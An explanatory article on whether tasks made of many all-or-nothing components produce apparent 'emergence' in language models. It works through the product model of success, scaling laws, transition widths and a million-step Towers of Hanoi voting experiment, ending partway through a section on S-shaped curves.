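# Do tasks that need many components produce sudden emergence? The product model of composite task success

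## What is a composite task, and what counts as sudden emergence?

A composite task counts as solved only if every one of its parts succeeds. An example is a sum with a ten-digit answer that is marked correct only if all ten digits are right. Suppose that successive versions of an AI model get 50%, 65%, 80% and 95% of single digits right. If errors in different digits are independent, the chance of a fully correct answer is the digit accuracy raised to the tenth power, which gives 0.1%, 1.3%, 11% and 60%. Someone who saw only whether whole answers were correct would conclude that the early versions could not add and that the last one had more or less learned to, even though digit accuracy rose by 15 percentage points with each version.

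Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, have produced many curves like the marks in this example. As developers built bigger models, performance on some tests stayed near zero for a long time and then rose sharply. In 2022 researchers began to call these jumps emergent abilities, and people concerned with AI safety took an interest because a dangerous ability might appear with as little warning. Whether the arithmetic of the ten-digit sum explains the jumps depends on what counts as a jump, and researchers have used the word "emergence" for at least three things.

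### The product model

A component is one part of a task that can succeed or fail. It may be a digit, a step in a proof, a subtask such as finding the right file, a skill, or a token (the word or fragment of a word that a language model produces at each step). Here n is the number of components, p is the probability that a given component succeeds (component success), and e = 1 − p is the probability that it fails (component error).

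All-or-nothing scoring gives no credit unless everything is right. The usual example is exact string match, which *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) defines as 1 if the output matches the target exactly and 0 otherwise. Some tasks don't have to be scored this way, since a teacher could mark a sum digit by digit. Other tasks are all-or-nothing in themselves. For example, a forty-line program with one fatal error does not run, regardless of how it is scored.

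The product model treats the probability of succeeding at the whole task, P, as the product of the components' success probabilities, P = p1 × p2 × … × pn, or p^n when they are all equal. A reliability handbook hosted by NAVSEA, the US Navy's ship-systems command, traces the formula to the engineers of the German V-1 missile in the Second World War, who reasoned that if one element survives with probability 1/x, then n identical elements all survive with probability (1/x)^n. Engineers sometimes call it Lusser's law, after the reliability pioneer Robert Lusser.

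The model needs two assumptions. *How can you evaluate reliability from the "bottom-up"*, a handbook page from NIST, the US standards institute, gives both for machines: the parts fail independently, and the first failure brings down the whole system.

Real tasks can break the product model's assumptions. NIST calls this a "series" model and also describes models for systems with spare parts, in which any r of the n components are enough. It limits all of these models, including the series model, to parts that nobody repairs. An AI model that rereads its sum and corrects a digit is making a repair, so p should be the chance that a digit is right at the end, after any checking. Multiple-choice tests break the requirement that every component succeed, because a model that gets every step of the reasoning wrong can still pick the right answer from four options a quarter of the time.

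Independence is the less realistic assumption for language models. A forgotten carry can make two digits wrong at once, and an unusually hard sum is hard in all its digits. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that tokens are not independent, but keep the assumption as an approximation. When components tend to succeed or fail together, whole-task success is usually higher than p^n.

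The model so far leaves open how p improves, and this is where scale comes in. Scale means model size (the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network), the amount of training data, or training compute, and researchers usually plot it on a logarithmic axis. A scaling law is the empirical regularity that a model's loss falls as a power of scale. Loss here is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token, averaged over many tokens, so a lower loss means better prediction. Schaeffer and colleagues write it as

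loss(N) = (N/c)^α

where N is the number of parameters, c a positive constant and α a negative one. Turning the logarithm back into a probability gives p = exp(−loss(N)), and an answer of n tokens then comes out right with probability P = exp(−n × loss(N)). Every quantity in this chain changes smoothly with N. They offer the power law as an illustration and do not insist on its exact form.

### What "emergent" meant in 2022

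BIG-bench (the Beyond the Imitation Game benchmark), by Srivastava and colleagues, was one of two large collaborations that set the vocabulary. Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* describes it as 204 tasks compiled by 450 researchers. On most of the tasks, scores improved smoothly and predictably as models got bigger. On others, scores stayed near zero for a while and then jumped, which Srivastava and colleagues called "breakthrough" behaviour.

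They also measure it with a number called "breakthroughness". The formula, which Schaeffer and colleagues reproduce, orders the models from smallest to largest and divides the gap between the best and worst scores by the typical step from one model to the next (strictly, the square root of the median squared step). The result is negative if the worst score came after the best. In the ten-digit example, breakthroughness is 3 for the digits and 6.4 for the whole answers. A straight line through four models always gives 3, and a straight line through forty gives 39, so the number is hard to interpret without knowing how many models were used.

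The other was a survey of earlier results, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, in which Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) defined an emergent ability as one that is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". They added that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extrapolating from small models, and that performance stays close to chance up to some critical scale and then rises well above chance. One of their examples covers three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, and then their scores rose sharply at 13 billion parameters. The same rise occurred in Google's LaMDA models at 68 billion.

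CSET's *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, an explainer from a Georgetown University research centre, points out that the one-sentence definition mentions neither suddenness nor surprise. Taken alone, the definition would cover the basketball skills that NBA players have but lacked at age five. Later versions add suddenness or unpredictability. Google's *Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models* (2022) calls a task emergent when it "unpredictably surges" from random performance at a specific threshold of scale. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes capabilities that "appear suddenly", but also reports that others contest the suddenness.

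Both collaborations saw early on that composite tasks might explain some of the jumps. Wei and colleagues warned that exact match on long answers "may disguise compounding incremental improvements as emergence", and that the same might be true of multi-step problems marked only on the final answer. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) cites BIG-bench among the works that link breakthroughs to compositional skills, which combine simpler ones.

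Wei and colleagues thought the explanation incomplete. It does not explain why accuracy on the intermediate steps rises above chance when it does. Jumps also appeared on classification tasks, where the model picks one option and the output has no string of parts to get right (though the reasoning behind the choice may well have parts). They also suggested that a problem that takes l steps in sequence may need a network at least on the order of l layers deep. The number of steps would then matter because a shallower network could not do the computation, not because the odds of success at each step multiply.

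### Three claims under one word

When people say that an ability emerged, they may mean that the performance curve is steep, that nobody could have forecast it, or that something new happened inside the model. Any one of these can easily be true without the others.

A curve is steep when performance rises from near zero to a substantial level over a short stretch of the horizontal axis. Smooth improvement in an underlying ability can produce such a curve. *Emergent abilities and grokking*, a post on the blog Windows on Theory, gives the example of an athlete training for a one-metre hurdle. The height she can jump grows smoothly, but her chance of clearing the hurdle shoots up as that height passes one metre. This task has only one component, so a pass mark can produce a steep curve even without a large n. The post also shows that as one coin's chance of landing heads improves, the chance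 that k coins all land heads rises much more sharply. The product model describes this second case, which we can call apparent emergence: whole-task success stays near zero and then rises quickly while component success improves smoothly.

Schaeffer and colleagues, who tested the idea on GPT-3 and other models, call the reported abilities a mirage for this reason. The word can mislead, because whole-task success really does rise and is often what users care about. Wei's *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* gives the example of 15 + 23, where a person wants 38 and an answer of 37 is not much help, even though it is close.

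Whether a jump is predictable depends on what the forecaster knows. A steep curve can be predictable, because anyone who could foresee the digit accuracies in the opening example could have computed the jump to 60% in advance. The difficulty is knowing which components to extrapolate. Windows on Theory notes that for many real tasks, people may not know how to break the task into simpler, predictable parts until they have solved it. CSET observes that in the arithmetic case, researchers devised the smooth metrics only after they had seen the jumps.

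Chance in training also makes emergence harder to forecast. Zhao and colleagues trained small models of several sizes on long addition, using hundreds of random seeds (the arbitrary starting points of training) at each size. At many sizes, the runs fell into two clusters, one that had learned to handle sums longer than those in training and one that had not. Depending on the seed, performance could rise smoothly or abruptly with size, even though the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually. A forecaster who knew the odds of success at the next size might therefore still be wrong about a particular model of that size.

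Novelty inside the model is the oldest of the three ideas, dating to the physicist Philip Anderson's 1972 essay *More Is Different*. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) argues that the word "emergence" should be reserved for this idea. In its example, physicists can predict a fluid's flow from bulk quantities such as pressure, without following each molecule, and this shorter description is what has emerged. The equivalent in a language model would be a new, simpler internal organisation that is enough to predict the model's behaviour. This organisation could develop gradually, so a sudden jump in test scores is not evidence of it on its own. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) adopts the same standard and reports that most of the 137 abilities on Wei and colleagues' list have not been tested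 against it.

Some internal thresholds exist. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) presents a retrieval problem that a network cannot solve at a given difficulty unless it has a minimum number of layers, and its author takes this as a strong counterargument to the mirage view. The result is a good counterexample to the claim that every jump comes from the scoring, but it doesn't show how many of the jumps on ordinary benchmarks have an internal threshold as their cause.

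The product model directly addresses only steepness. It converts component probabilities into a whole-task probability, so it can show how a gentle curve in p becomes a steep one in P. It can forecast P only from a forecast of p. It has no term for what happens inside the network, so it can't show whether p rose because the network applies an old method more reliably or because it learned a new one.

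### Steep along which axis, and compared with what?

Even steepness still needs a precise definition. The table adds a scaling law to the ten-digit example, with the loss per digit inversely proportional to the square root of model size. This exponent keeps the arithmetic simple.

| Digit accuracy | Loss per digit | Model size (first model = 1) | Whole-answer success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 1 | 0.1% |
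| 65% | 0.43 | 2.6 | 1.3% |
| 80% | 0.22 | 9.6 | 11% |
| 95% | 0.05 | 183 | 60% |

Plotted against digit accuracy, whole-answer success rises by far the most steeply in the last of the three steps. In that step, a 15-point gain in digit accuracy adds 49 points of whole-answer success, while the same gain in the first step adds only about 1 point. But the last step takes a nineteenfold increase in model size. Plotted against model size on a logarithmic axis, it is still the steepest, at roughly 38 points per tenfold increase compared with 3 for the first step. On a linear axis, it is the flattest of the three because the final model is so much larger than the others.

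Researchers have used several of these axes. Wei and colleagues mostly plot against the logarithm of training compute, but in one case they use perplexity. Perplexity measures prediction error on ordinary text and falls as the loss falls. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) also uses perplexity, and its plots show scores on BIG-bench's breakthrough tasks climbing steeply once perplexity drops below 8. Wei defends the logarithmic axis by arguing that developers scale models by multiples (Google's PaLM models have 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters), and adds that GPT-3's jump in arithmetic between 7 and 13 billion parameters is still visible on a linear axis.

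Whether a jump looks sudden also depends on how the models are spaced. On three-digit addition, Berti and colleagues give accuracies of 1% at 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. The last two models differ thirteenfold in size with none in between, so we can't tell from these figures whether accuracy rises abruptly or gradually across that range.

Whether a curve looks steep also depends on what it is compared with. Almost any improvement looks sudden next to a flat line at chance level. It is more informative to compare the whole task with its own components, or a task that has many components with a similar one that has few, on the same axis. As models improve along a stated axis, does whole-task success rise from near zero to near certainty over a shorter distance than component success does? And does that distance shrink as the number of components, n, grows?

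## How do small gains on each component add up to large gains on the whole task?

In the product model, whole-task success depends almost entirely on the expected number of failed components. If n components each fail with probability e, an average of n × e fail per attempt. A task with 100 components and a 1% error rate per component has one expected failure, as does a task with 1,000 components and a 0.1% error rate, and both succeed about 37% of the time.

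To see why, write P = p^n as (1 − e)^n and take natural logarithms:

ln P = n × ln(1 − e)

For small e, ln(1 − e) is close to −e, so ln P is close to −ne, and

P ≈ exp(−ne)

The approximation leaves out a term of about −ne²/2, so it slightly overstates P. For 100 components with 5% error each, it gives 0.67%, while the exact value is 0.59%. With errors of 1% or less, the approximation is within 0.2 percentage points of the exact value.

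The table applies the exact formula to a task with 100 components.

| Component success p | Component error e | Expected failures ne | Whole-task success P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 5% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 0.975 | 2.5% | 2.5 | 8% |
| 0.99 | 1% | 1 | 37% |
| 0.995 | 0.5% | 0.5 | 61% |
| 0.999 | 0.1% | 0.1 | 90% |

From the first row to the last, component success rises by only 4.9 percentage points, but whole-task success rises from about 0.6% to 90%. The change is less puzzling if we look at the component error rate, which falls fiftyfold.

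### What a small improvement is worth

Because ln P = n × ln p, a small relative gain in p produces a relative gain in P that is about n times as large. With ten components, a 1% relative gain in p raises P by about 10% of its value (more precisely, 10.5%). This approximation holds only while the relative gain in P is small. With 100 components, the same 1% gain in p multiplies P by 1.01^100, or about 2.7, rather than the 2 that the approximation gives. A large relative gain can still be small in absolute terms. For example, a 10% relative gain raises a success rate of 0.6% to 0.66%.

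Halving every component's error changes the success rate from exp(−ne) to exp(−ne/2), which is its square root. A success rate of 1% therefore rises to 10%, and one of 81% rises to 90%. The table contains two more examples, from 0.6% to 8% and from 37% to 61%. Other cuts work the same way. A tenfold cut in errors takes P to its tenth root, which raises 1% to 63%. The rule doesn't depend on n or e, so if the product model holds and errors are small, the current success rate is enough to work out what halving the errors would do.

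The number of percentage points that a given proportional cut in errors adds to P depends on where P starts. Cutting e by a small fraction d adds about d × ne × exp(−ne), which is largest when ne = 1 and P is about 37%. A 10% cut in errors adds about 4 percentage points there. It adds only 0.6 of a point when P is 1%, because an attempt that avoids one failure usually has another. It adds 1 point when P is 90%, because few failures remain to be removed. Halving the errors adds most when P starts at 25%, and raises it to 50%.

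Suppose a developer starts with a success rate of 0.01% on the whole task and repeatedly halves each component's error rate. The success rate rises to 1%, 10%, 32%, 56%, 75% and 87%. The components improve by the same proportion each time, but the developer sees slow progress, then fast, then slow again. Whether the curve looks the same when plotted against model size or compute depends on how much extra scale each halving takes.

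### How long a task can be

The same equation gives the longest task that a system completes with probability s. Setting p^n = s and solving for n gives

n = ln s / ln p

For a task to succeed with probability s = 50%, it can have about 69 components if each succeeds with probability p = 0.99, and about 693 if p = 0.999. When the error rate per component, e = 1 − p, is small, the maximum length is close to ln(1/s)/e, so cutting the error rate tenfold makes the feasible task about ten times as long. The last fraction of a percentage point can therefore matter a lot. Raising component success from 90% to 99% adds about 62 components to the maximum length at 50% task success, while raising it from 99% to 99.9% adds about 624.

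Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, credit this formula to Sinha and colleagues, who studied long execution in language models. Peng, Lyu and colleagues use p^n as a null model, which gives the expected success rate if longer tasks contain more work but no harder work. In their example, a coding agent completes each of four independent repairs 80% of the time when tested separately. The formula predicts that it will complete all four only 41% of the time, so a low score on the full job doesn't by itself show that the agent handles long jobs badly.

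The feasible length also shrinks quickly as the required reliability rises. At p = 0.99, a system that can complete 69 components half the time can complete only 22 with 80% reliability, 10 with 90% reliability and one with 99% reliability. The ratios between these lengths are the same at any p, so the 50% length is always about 6.6 times the 90% length.

### When some components are weaker than others

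The US Department of Defense's *Electronic Reliability Design Handbook* (1998), the source of the V-1 story, credits the formula for equally reliable parts to Eric Pieruschka. Real components are rarely equally reliable, so engineers more often use the general form, which gives each part its own reliability. NIST uses this form to calculate the reliability of assemblies from their components, and then of whole systems from their assemblies.

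Raising one component's success p_i while the others stay fixed changes P at a rate equal to the product of all the others, which is P/p_i. The smaller p_i is, the larger this slope, so an equal absolute gain is worth most on the weakest component. Take four components with success rates of 90%, 90%, 90% and 60%, which together give 43.7%. Five extra points on the weakest component add 3.6 points to the whole, and five extra points on one of the others add 2.4. (This says nothing about which gain is easier to get. The weakest component may be weak because it is hard to improve.)

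A product of probabilities can't be larger than its smallest factor. If an agent finds the right file only 40% of the time, it can't complete the whole repair more than 40% of the time, however well it does everything after that. The halving rule also fails when one component doesn't improve. Suppose the file search succeeds 40% of the time and everything else together succeeds 50% of the time, for a total of 20%. Halving all the other errors raises the total to about 28%. Halving the file search's error as well, which raises its success rate to 70%, would raise the total to about 49%.

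Averages can hide a weak component. If nine components always succeed and a tenth succeeds 40% of the time, the average is 94%. Raising 94% to the tenth power gives 54%, but the whole task succeeds only 40% of the time. For sets of tasks, Peng and colleagues similarly advise multiplying the stage success rates within each task before averaging over the tasks, because multiplying the average stage rates can give a different answer.

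When all the errors are small, P is close to exp(−(e1 + e2 + … + en)), which depends only on their total. For example, if a task has 99 components with 0.1% error and one with 10% error, the weak component accounts for about half of the expected failures, and whole-task success is 82%. Reducing that component's error to 0.1% raises success to 90%, while halving the error of the other 99 raises it only to 86%.

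The way a task is divided into components also has no effect on the product. A hundred steps at 99% each give the same result as ten ten-step blocks at 90.4% each. In the product model, cutting a task into smaller pieces therefore raises the success rate only if the pieces become more reliable for some reason other than their size, or if their size makes it practical to repeat or check them.

### A million steps without an error

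Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) apply this to the Towers of Hanoi in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. The puzzle has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks, the shortest solution takes 2^D − 1 moves, which is 63 for six disks and 1,048,575 for twenty.

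Earlier researchers had asked reasoning models to produce the whole solution at once. According to Meyerson and colleagues, the models' success rate was high up to five or six disks, then plummeted to zero. Compounding predicts some of this drop. Each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves, and doubling n squares P. A model that solved six disks 90% of the time would solve seven 81% of the time, eight 66%, nine 43% and eleven only 3%. Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), a post from the lab that ran the million-step experiment, reports that the models failed completely beyond about eight disks. A constant error rate per step could produce so quick a collapse only if success at six disks was already well below 90%.

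*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) examines the loss of accuracy on a variant of the puzzle. The prompt gives an algorithm, and the disks carry shuffled labels so a memorised solution doesn't help. A model in which small random errors accumulate fits the results, and the paper takes this as evidence against a failure of reasoning as the cause.

If errors build up in this way, an unaided model cannot solve the puzzle with twenty disks. A 95% chance of a perfect solution requires an error rate per step below about 1 in 20 million. The model that Meyerson and colleagues used had an error rate of around 1 in 1,000.

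Their system, MAKER, makes a separate call to the language model for every move. The prompt contains the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model returns the next move and the resulting position. Under this mechanical strategy, the model moves the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move did not involve it, and otherwise makes the only legal move that leaves it in place. No prompt contains a long record of earlier moves, which would tend to make the model's output less reliable.

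MAKER then samples several answers for each move and stops as soon as one answer is k votes ahead of every other. To analyse this rule, Meyerson and colleagues take the worst case, in which the right answer (with probability p) has a single rival (with probability 1 − p). Each vote moves the right answer's lead up or down by one, and voting stops at +k or −k. Every sequence of votes that ends at +k has a mirror image, with right and wrong votes swapped, that ends at −k. The sequence that ends at +k has exactly k more right votes than wrong ones, which makes it (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as its mirror image. The right answer therefore wins with probability

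p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

When errors are small, voting reduces the error rate of a step from e to about e^k. Multiplying the success rates of all the steps then gives the chance of a perfect solution. The figures below are calculated from this formula and are not measurements.

| Error on a single vote | Perfect 20-disk solution, lead of 1 | Lead of 2 | Lead of 3 | Lead of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
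| 1 in 100 | about 0% | about 0% | 34% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 0% | 35% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Each extra vote in the required lead multiplies the remaining error by about e, the error rate of a single vote, so the lead needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of steps. The total number of votes for s steps then grows as s × ln s.

To choose a model and a value of k, Meyerson and colleagues measured errors on random samples of single moves, for which they knew the right answer. The step error differed between models but stayed stable as the number of disks grew. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, had the lowest error among the proprietary models in their cost comparison, but they chose the smaller gpt-4.1-mini, which does no extended reasoning, because it would make the whole job far cheaper. A lead of three votes was enough for their target of a 95% chance of success,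 and required just over three valid votes per move, or a little more than three million in total.

Voting is affordable only because the pieces are small. If each call produced a block of m moves, two answers would agree only if all m moves matched, and the expected cost would grow exponentially with m. By their formula, at a 99% success rate per step, using blocks of 1,000 moves would cost more than 10,000 times as much as using single moves.

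In the full run, MAKER got all 1,048,575 moves right. One perfect run can't confirm a forecast of 95%, but without voting, a step error rate of 1 in 1,000 would have made the chance of a perfect run about exp(−1,000). The prompt supplied the strategy, so the experiment tested only execution. In a preliminary test on multiplication, gpt-4.1-mini also had to break the problem into parts. With voting, it got a perfect score on pairs of five-digit numbers and 95% on pairs of six-digit numbers.

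### Why repeated errors must not coincide

With an average step error of 1 in 1,000, how much voting helps depends on how the errors are spread across steps. If every step goes wrong once in 1,000 tries, the correct answer will nearly always win the vote. But if one step in 1,000 goes wrong on every try and the others never do, voting doesn't help, because a million-step task would contain about 1,000 steps on which every vote is wrong.

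Voting helps on a step only if the right answer is more likely than any particular wrong one. If a wrong answer is more likely, voting lowers the chance of getting the step right. For example, if a step has a 40% chance of the right answer and a 60% chance of one wrong answer, the right answer will win a lead-of-three vote only 23% of the time. The whole task can then succeed at most 23% of the time, compared with at most 40% if the step is tried once.

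Meyerson and colleagues checked for this by running gpt-4.1-mini twice on the same 10,000 randomly chosen steps. No step went wrong both times. This is good evidence that most errors don't repeat, but the sample covered only about 1% of the task and could easily have missed a few steps where they do.

The full run did contain some correlated errors. If errors were independent and equally likely on every step, the first two votes would both be wrong on no more than one or two steps. The actual number was much higher when very long answers were accepted and badly formatted ones were repaired. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, often because the model had become confused and was repeating itself. MAKER therefore discards any answer that is longer than 750 tokens or breaks the required format, and samples another. This barely changes the average error rate,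 because such answers are rare, but it reduces the number of steps on which errors repeat.

One step still took 18 votes. In the sample answers for that step, the model sometimes treated the first disk in a peg's list as the top disk, although the top disk is listed last. It wrote the resulting position in two different ways, which split the mistaken votes between two wrong answers. Meyerson and colleagues accept that a few steps had much higher error rates than the rest for no apparent reason, and that one such step can be enough to make a long task fail.

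In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tested models on Checkers Jumping, asking for one move per call. In this puzzle, two blocks of n pieces swap places on a one-dimensional board in (n + 1)² − 1 moves. As in the Hanoi experiment, they gave the models the strategy. Most moves had almost no errors, but on a few hard ones OpenAI's o4-mini was wrong more than half the time once n reached 12. With lead-of-three voting, it solved the puzzle in 76% of runs at n = 11, 16% at n = 12 and none at n = 13, which takes only 195 moves. On the Towers of Hanoi, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on every step with up to 12 disks.

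With voting, the newer GPT-5.2 succeeded in every run at n = 14, in none at n = 15 and in 96% at n = 16. If p is fixed, p^n cannot rise as n grows, so the result must depend on which moves a given puzzle contains.

Pushkin and Abbé got past many of the hard moves by making the steps less isolated from each other. When the votes on a move disagree, their method has the model work out eight moves at a time, from the current position and the previous one, and then votes again on the disputed move. This raised o4-mini from 0% to 76% at n = 13, and GPT-5.2 from 0% to 100% at n = 15. They also found that different models struggle with largely different moves, and suggest that combining models might help.

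Checking each result and retrying after a rejection has a similar weakness. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, analyse a procedure that keeps the first answer to pass a check and abandons the task if R answers in a row fail it. Let r be the chance that the check rejects an attempt, and a the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If neither is exceeded at any step, N steps all come out right with probability of at least

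[(1 − r^R) × (1 − a)]^N

More retries shrink r^R but leave a unchanged. Liu and colleagues give a hypothetical example with 100 steps, a check that rejects half of all attempts, up to 12 tries per step and a wrong-acceptance share of 0.02%. The procedure succeeds at least 95.6% of the time and needs fewer than 200 attempts on average. If the wrong-acceptance share were 1%, the guaranteed success rate could not exceed 37%, however many retries the procedure allowed.

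## Does the rise in success become sharper as the number of components grows?

In the product model, whether the rise becomes sharper with more components depends on what success is plotted against. The curve is much steeper for a longer task when plotted against component success. But short and long tasks have curves of the same shape when plotted against the logarithm of scale, if each halving of the component errors takes the same multiple of model size or compute. This is because the halving rule doesn't depend on n, so repeated halving gives the same sequence of success rates on both tasks, though the sequence starts at lower errors on the longer one.

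We can compare curves by their transition width, the distance along a stated axis over which whole-task success rises from 10% to 90%. The widths below are calculated from the product model, not measured on AI systems.

### Against component success

With n equally reliable and independent components, P = p^n reaches a level q when p = q^(1/n). The transition width along the p axis is therefore

0.9^(1/n) − 0.1^(1/n)

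| Components n | p when P = 10% | p when P = 50% | p when P = 90% | Transition width | Cut in component error from P = 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.80 | 9-fold |
| 10 | 0.794 | 0.933 | 0.990 | 0.195 | 19.6-fold |
| 100 | 0.977 | 0.993 | 0.9989 | 0.022 | 21.6-fold |
| 1,000 | 0.9977 | 0.9993 | 0.9999 | 0.0022 | 21.8-fold |

The rise in task success plotted against p becomes sharper as n grows. For large n, its width is close to (ln 9)/n, or about 2.2/n, so ten times as many components make it about ten times narrower. The rise also sharpens when plotted against the loss per component, −ln p, where its width is exactly (ln 9)/n. The coin plots on Windows on Theory show the sharpening on both axes.

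Measured by how far the errors must fall, success rises more slowly when a task has many components. The last column of the table shows that a single component goes from 10% to 90% success when its error falls ninefold, while a task with many components needs a cut of nearly 22-fold, because its expected number of failures has to fall from 2.3 to 0.105, a factor of 21.9. The longer task's rise looks faster against p only because all of this improvement happens within a narrow range, say from 97.7% to 99.9%.

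### Against the logarithm of scale

Suppose now that each component's loss falls as a power of scale. Writing C for scale, a for the loss at C = 1 and k for the speed of improvement, we have

p = exp(−a × C^(−k))

P = exp(−n × a × C^(−k))

This is the illustrative scaling law that Schaeffer and colleagues use, in slightly different notation. The number of components appears only as a multiplier of a, and a larger scale can cancel it exactly. If P_n(C) is the success rate on a task with n components, then

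P_n(C) = P_1(C / n^(1/k))

A model therefore needs n^(1/k) times the scale to do as well on n components as on one. Multiplying the scale by a constant is a shift on a logarithmic axis, so adding components moves the whole curve to the right without changing its shape.

To find the width, note that P is 10% when naC^(−k) is 2.303 and 90% when it is 0.105. The scale has to grow by a factor of

21.9^(1/k)

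which does not contain n. With k = 1, the rise from 10% to 90% takes about 22 times the scale, for one component or a million. With k = 0.5, it takes about 478 times. With k = 0.1, it would take more than thirteen orders of magnitude.

In the ten-digit sum, for example, the loss per digit was 0.69 for a model of size 1 and fell in inverse proportion to the square root of model size, so k = 0.5.

| Digits in the answer | Model size when P = 10% | Model size when P = 50% | Model size when P = 90% |
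|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 1 | 43 |
| 10 | 9.1 | 100 | 4,330 |
| 100 | 906 | 10,000 | 433,000 |

Each row is the row above multiplied by 100. On a linear axis, the rise becomes more gradual with every added component, because the distance from 10% to 90% success grows from 43 units of model size to about 432,000. For the same tasks and models, adding components makes the curve sharper when plotted against component success, leaves its sharpness unchanged against the logarithm of model size, and makes it flatter against model size itself.

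Schaeffer and colleagues write that longer answers show a sharp and unpredictable rise on a logarithmic size axis. In their formula, the curve for five tokens is the curve for one token moved to the right by a factor of 5^(1/k). Their plot covers models from roughly 1 billion to 100 billion parameters. In a fixed range like this, a short answer can already be near the top of its curve while a longer one still shows the flat part at the bottom and then the climb. The longer answer therefore looks more sudden, but a plot that included smaller models would show the same flat part for the short answer, at least if the scaling law held at those sizes.

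The shift result also assumes that a large enough model would make no errors. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, start with a scaling law that includes an irreducible loss for each token, which scaling cannot remove. They then set this loss to zero on the grounds that a sufficiently capable model could pass the test. If a loss of b remained for every component, P could never exceed exp(−nb). With b = 0.001, this ceiling is 90% for 100 components and 37% for 1,000. The success curves for longer tasks would then level off lower as well as rise later, and some would never reach 90%.

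### The log(−log P) plot

There is a way of plotting these curves that makes the shift easy to see. Taking logarithms of P twice, with a change of sign in between, gives

ln(−ln P) = ln n + ln a − k × ln C

Plotted against ln C, ln(−ln(success rate)) is a straight line with slope −k. Having n components instead of one raises the line by ln n without changing its slope. Higher points on this plot mean lower success rates, with 0.1% at 1.93, 10% at 0.83 and 90% at −2.25. The vertical distance from 10% to 90% is always 3.08, so only a steeper line could make the transition shorter.

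Hu and colleagues use this plot to test whether a task follows the scaling law. They call a straight line scaling-law growth, a curve that flattens as models get bigger (convex) sub-scaling-law growth, and a curve that steepens (concave) super-scaling-law growth, or "accelerated emergence". They point out that all three resemble exponential growth when performance first becomes noticeable, and that an ordinary plot of success rates doesn't distinguish them. The number of components is also hard to infer from the curve, because a task with ten times as many components gives the same curve as one whose components have ten times the loss.

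### Why the curve looks sudden anyway

The curve looks sudden because its lower end is so flat, even though the rise takes 22 or 478 times the scale. Under the scaling law, dividing the scale by r raises P to the power r^k. With k = 1, a model that succeeds 10% of the time would have succeeded once in a hundred million attempts at an eighth of its size. Success changes much more slowly near the top of the curve, where a model at 90% reaches only about 97% when its scale quadruples.

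A success rate of 0.1% is barely detectable on a benchmark with 1,000 questions, where it amounts to about one correct answer. With k = 1, tripling the scale raises the rate to 10%, or about a hundred correct answers. Going from 10% to 50% takes another factor of 3.3, from 50% to 90% a factor of 6.6, and from 90% to 99% a factor of 10.5. The apparent jump is the start of the rise, and each later stage requires a larger increase in scale.

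By the formula, a 1% increase in scale raises P by about k × (−ln P) percent of its current value. Suppose k = 1. When P is one in a million, −ln P is 13.8, so P grows roughly as the fourteenth power of scale. When P reaches 37%, it grows in proportion to scale, and after that more slowly.

In the formula, single components have the same steep lower tail, but in practice they rarely show it. A model that guesses gets one digit in ten right, so no model's success rate on a single digit would ever be as low as one in a hundred million. A model that guesses ten digits gets them all right only once in ten billion attempts, which is indistinguishable from zero on any ordinary test. The composite task can therefore show the whole curve, including the flat start, while its components show only the upper part.

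The two curves also rise at different scales. In the example with 100 digits, whole-answer success goes from 10% to 90% while digit accuracy goes from 97.7% to 99.9%. On the same logarithmic axis, the composite curve rises steeply while the component curve is almost level. This is why component success, measured in percentage points, gives so little warning of the composite rise. But that rise is no narrower than the components' own rise, which happened at much smaller scales.

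### When component success follows an S-shaped curve

The exact shift depends on the scaling law. Another natural choice is the logistic curve, which starts near zero, rises fastest at 50% and levels off near 100%. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives one reason to consider S-shaped curves. It describes a toy model in which a network must learn many separate skills, each with a sigmoidal learning curve. Some of these skills are needed much more often in the training data than others.

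Let x be the natural logarithm of scale, measured from the point where a component succeeds half the time. Then p = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), and P has slope

n × p^n × (1 − p)

This slope is largest at p = n/(n + 1), where it equals (n/(n + 1))^(n + 1). For one component the maximum slope is 0.25. It rises to 0.35 for ten components and 0.366 for a hundred, and never exceeds 1/e, or about 0.368.

| Components n | Maximum slope | Transition width in ln C | Increase in scale from P = 10% to 90% |
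|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 | 4.39 | 81-fold |
| 2 | 0.296 | 3.69 | 40-fold |
| 10 | 0.350 | 3.20 | 24-fold |
| 100 | 0.366 | 3.10 | 22-fold |
| Limit | 0.368 | 3.08 | 21.9-fold |

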